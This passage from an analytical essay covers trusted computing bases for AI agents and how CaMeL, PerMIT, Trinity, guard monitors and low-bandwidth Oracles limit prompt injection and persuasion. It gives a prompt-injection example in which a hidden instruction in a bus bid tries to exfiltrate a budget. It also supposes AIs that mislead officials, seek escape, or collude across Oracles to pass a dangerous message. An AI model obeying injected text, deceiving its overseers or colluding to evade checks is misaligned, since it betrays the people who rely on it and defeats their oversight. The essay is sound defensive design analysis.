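Security engineers use a similar design for AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as email and databases. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. For example, a bus company could hide an instruction in its bid telling the city's agent to send the company the confidential budget.

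Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the CaMeL defense in 2025. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Suppose an official asks the agent to find the lowest bid and email it to the finance officer.

1. A planning model reads the official's request, but none of the bids, and writes a short program. The program opens each bid, extracts the price, picks the lowest and emails it to the finance officer.
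2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the bids and extracts the prices. If it obeys a hidden instruction, the most it can do is return a wrong value.
3. The planning model works with labels that stand for the prices and does not see the text of the bids.
4. Conventional software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before it calls a tool, it checks the city's policy. The policy could allow a price from a bid to go to the finance officer, for example, but forbid the software to send email to an address that came from a bid.
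5. If the policy requires it, the software asks the official to confirm the action.

The hidden instruction can't add a step that emails the budget, because the planning model writes the program before anything opens the bids. This protection works even if neither model recognizes the attack. But it doesn't guarantee that the program does what the official wanted, so for that policy the planning model is in the trusted base, just as the translator is.

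Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the design assumes tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". If an agent works through mouse clicks, the software has little to check. The design can also make an agent much less useful. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks in an automated test on changing situations. CaMeL probably failed because the agent had to revise its plan in response to what it read, which the design prevents. The result therefore reflects the tasks least suited to CaMeL, and it may do much better on tasks with predictable steps.

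PerMIT, which protects an agent's long-term memory, gives back some of this flexibility. Its planning model can revise its plan, but text from outside reaches it only after someone approves the exact wording at a checkpoint. Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how outside text can influence the agent and checked the core of the proof in Lean. Let *D* be everything the checkpoint displays, together with the decisions made there, and let *B* be everything the agent does and says. If two runs begin in the same state and have the same user input and the same randomness, then

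*D*₁ = *D*₂ ⇒ *B*₁ = *B*₂,

however much the hidden text differs between them. Outside text can thus influence the agent only through what the checkpoint displays. In the paper's tests, no attack succeeded when language models made the approval decisions. But the theorem doesn't show that those decisions are right, and the paper notes that trust in a value means someone authorized it, not that it is true. Whoever approves the text, whether a person or a model, is in the trusted base.

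### Where recent designs put the model

Designs from 2026 disagree about whether the language model belongs in the base.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) leaves the model out of the trusted computing base. In its Trinity architecture, the model proposes an action from a fixed list. A conventional program then applies a function σ, which takes the action, its details and the context and returns either "allow" or "deny". If σ allows the action, another trusted program carries it out. Nothing the model writes can change σ, so if engineers have implemented σ correctly and every action passes through it, σ will deny a forbidden action no matter what argument is made for it. Trinity also labels information by sensitivity and blocks transfers that break the rules.

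Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, draw a similar boundary. Their trusted base contains the policy engine, permission checks, isolation controls and audit records, but not language models, summarizers or classifiers. They concede that some policies need a classifier to judge, for instance, whether a document is sensitive. Their software would then reliably enforce the classifier's verdict even if it was wrong. Under the test for a trusted base, such a classifier belongs in the base for any policy that depends on it.

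*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts the model's weights and standing instructions inside the trusted computing base, along with the software that isolates tools and stores passwords. It also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output other software must validate. These statements are consistent because the weights are in the base on the grounds that tampering with them could undermine the system's security, which doesn't mean the model's output is reliable.

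| Design | Language model | Other parts of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Outside | Action gate, information labels, trusted programs that carry out actions |
| Agent Operating Systems | Outside, along with classifiers | Policy engine, permission checks, isolation, audit records |
| Dehghantanha's survey | Weights and standing instructions inside | Tool isolation, stored passwords, document index |
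| Agent libOS | Output outside | Runtime software, storage, host computer, and the human operator when giving approval |

The boundary is hardest to draw where software has to judge meaning. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that an injected instruction inside a tool's reply is well-formed data, so an ordinary operating system has no rule against it. Its design filters and labels outside text before it reaches the model. Fixed rules can record where a text came from, but recognizing a disguised instruction would probably take a language model or another learned classifier, which the system would then rely on too.

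### Guarding a learned component with simpler ones

Rushby, who studied trusted bases in the 1980s, has since applied the same reasoning to AI. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two approaches. The first, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to try to make the AI itself reliable through training, testing and built-in safeguards. The second, their own dependability perspective, is to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that monitor its behavior. Engineers used similar methods for purchased software whose origins they couldn't verify.

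Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards because testing alone can't support the strongest safety claims. Critical computer systems may need to fail less than once in a billion uses, and to justify claiming that rate, engineers need to understand how the system works as well as test it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for current AI. With good guards, engineers can make strong claims about the whole system while assuming little about the AI inside it.

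For a guard to work, engineers must define an error well enough for the guard to detect it, and the guard must be able to observe the information it needs. Both requirements are hard to meet for the translator. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a self-driving car, a guard can calculate whether the car is too close to another vehicle, but it has to find that vehicle first, which usually takes machine learning. They suggest using different kinds of sensors and models, limiting each to narrow conditions, and putting further guards around the guards until the outermost ones are conventional software.

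A guard against misleading explanations would need a human model, because it would have to work out what the officials believe. Adding more guards would not let a conventional program do this check unless someone could write down what counts as a false impression. Conventional programs can still catch errors that don't depend on the listener. One can compare every number in an explanation with the mediator's calculations, and another can reject a claim about road closures that the city's records don't support.

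Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that engineers often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly. This mistake is more likely when an AI can talk, because it becomes part of how people work. An analysis of the bus planner that covered only the software would leave out the officials.

### Permitted text and the person who reads it

All these checks govern actions and flows of data. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that Trinity prevents actions the user is not permitted to take but does not prevent harm through permitted ones. If a user may send email, the system can't stop a harmful email that follows the rules. The translator's explanations are also permitted text, so almost any manipulation in them would pass the checks.

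Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that lists the human operator among its trusted components whenever it accepts that person's approval. Acquiring new tools or abilities gives an agent no additional permissions. An action goes ahead only if the agent has permission for it, the action fits the current task and the resource budget, and the policy or a person approves it. A person's approval can't make up for a missing permission. In one set of 33 test tasks, the system allowed none of 119 actions it should have blocked and blocked none of 119 it should have allowed. Zhang describes the results as specific to the configurations tested.

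For a rule such as "the city builds only networks that the officials approve", the officials are thus part of the trusted base. The mediator can check that an approval is genuine, came from the right person and covers exactly this network, but every check will still pass if the translator persuaded that person with a misleading explanation.

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof. An official who reads the translator's explanation doesn't meet that requirement, because the explanation is meant to change her mind. In experiments, AI systems have changed people's opinions considerably, even when researchers limited them to about 50 words per message. Showing the official the exact weight before she approves it, as PerMIT does with text, protects her against a secret change to the weight. It helps her less in understanding what the weight means, which she may know only from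 the translator.

She could get a second explanation from someone else, such as the city's own engineers. That would help if they understood the formula and hadn't learned about the plan from the translator. The city would then rely on the engineers too, and would need to employ people who could do much of the translator's job.

### Making the channel narrow

If any text could be persuasive, designers might restrict the amount of text. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) studied an "Oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. They assumed the worst case, in which the Oracle is extremely intelligent, wants to escape, and could persuade people to release it if allowed to write anything. Their low-bandwidth Oracle must choose its answer from a list that people have made sure contains nothing dangerous.

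A channel that carries *k* bits can deliver at most 2*ᵏ* different messages, so a one-bit channel can deliver only two. Suppose the officials ask whether to choose the network that serves the outlying district, and the translator may answer only yes or no. They can check in advance that neither answer contains a threat, flattery or a false story about roads at night.

But one bit is enough to choose between two networks. If the officials follow the answer, a dishonest translator controls the outcome without persuading anyone. They could ask something software can verify, such as whether a network exceeds the budget, but the mediator can answer that without the translator. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their Oracle mainly to prevent escape, and they rely on a reward for good answers to make it helpful. The city would need a way to judge afterward whether the translator's yes was right.

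With *k* = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible messages. This is still very little free text. If the translator has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, each piece takes up to 15.6 bits, so 20 bits don't cover even two arbitrary pieces. A form uses the bits better:

| Field | Choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended network | 2 | 1 |
| Main reason, from a fixed list | 8 | 3 |
| District that loses most | up to 256 | 8 |
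| Time lost there per trip, in steps of 10 seconds | 256 | 8 |

The officials would learn, for example, that the translator recommends the second network because of night shifts, and that trips in one district will take four minutes longer. Reading all of the million possible messages, at ten seconds each, would take about 2,900 hours, but people could check the form's wording and fields much faster.

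They would not learn how the night shifts affected the weights, what other networks the solver evaluated, or how certain the travel data are. The form also leaves out the 100,000 minutes a day that the city gives up. Including that number would take 17 bits and leave only 3 for everything else. The mediator could calculate and display it separately, along with any other figure that someone has thought to ask for. But the form can't report a problem that nobody anticipated, such as buses that reach the hospital just after the night shift begins. An official who doesn't understand the recommendation also can't ask for it to be reworded.

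Each additional question lets the translator convey more information. After *n* answers of *k* bits each, it has chosen among up to 2*ⁿᵏ* combinations, so the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions carry as much as one 20-bit form. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers can be safe individually and dangerous together. In their example, people believe that messages of up to 5 bits are safe but need to pick one of 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. They could get half of the answer from each of two Oracles. If nobody can judge the first half without the second, the Oracles could cooperate on a dangerous message. The safe procedure is to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. An explanation rarely divides into parts that people can verify separately, because its effect depends on how the parts fit together.

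Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, can give answers of any length. It earns a reward only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and software later compares that answer with what happened. On all other occasions, people read the answer but the Oracle earns nothing, so it gains nothing by influencing them. The city could use such a system to forecast travel times, which software can measure later, but not to explain a plan, because an explanation succeeds only if somebody reads and understands it.

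A narrow channel doesn't limit the translator's capacity: it can have a detailed model of every official, because it has so few ways to use what it knows. But the people who write the form become part of the trusted base. They decide which eight reasons the translator may give and which losses it can report, so they have to anticipate what the officials will need to know and how they will understand it, which is most of what the city wanted the translator to do.
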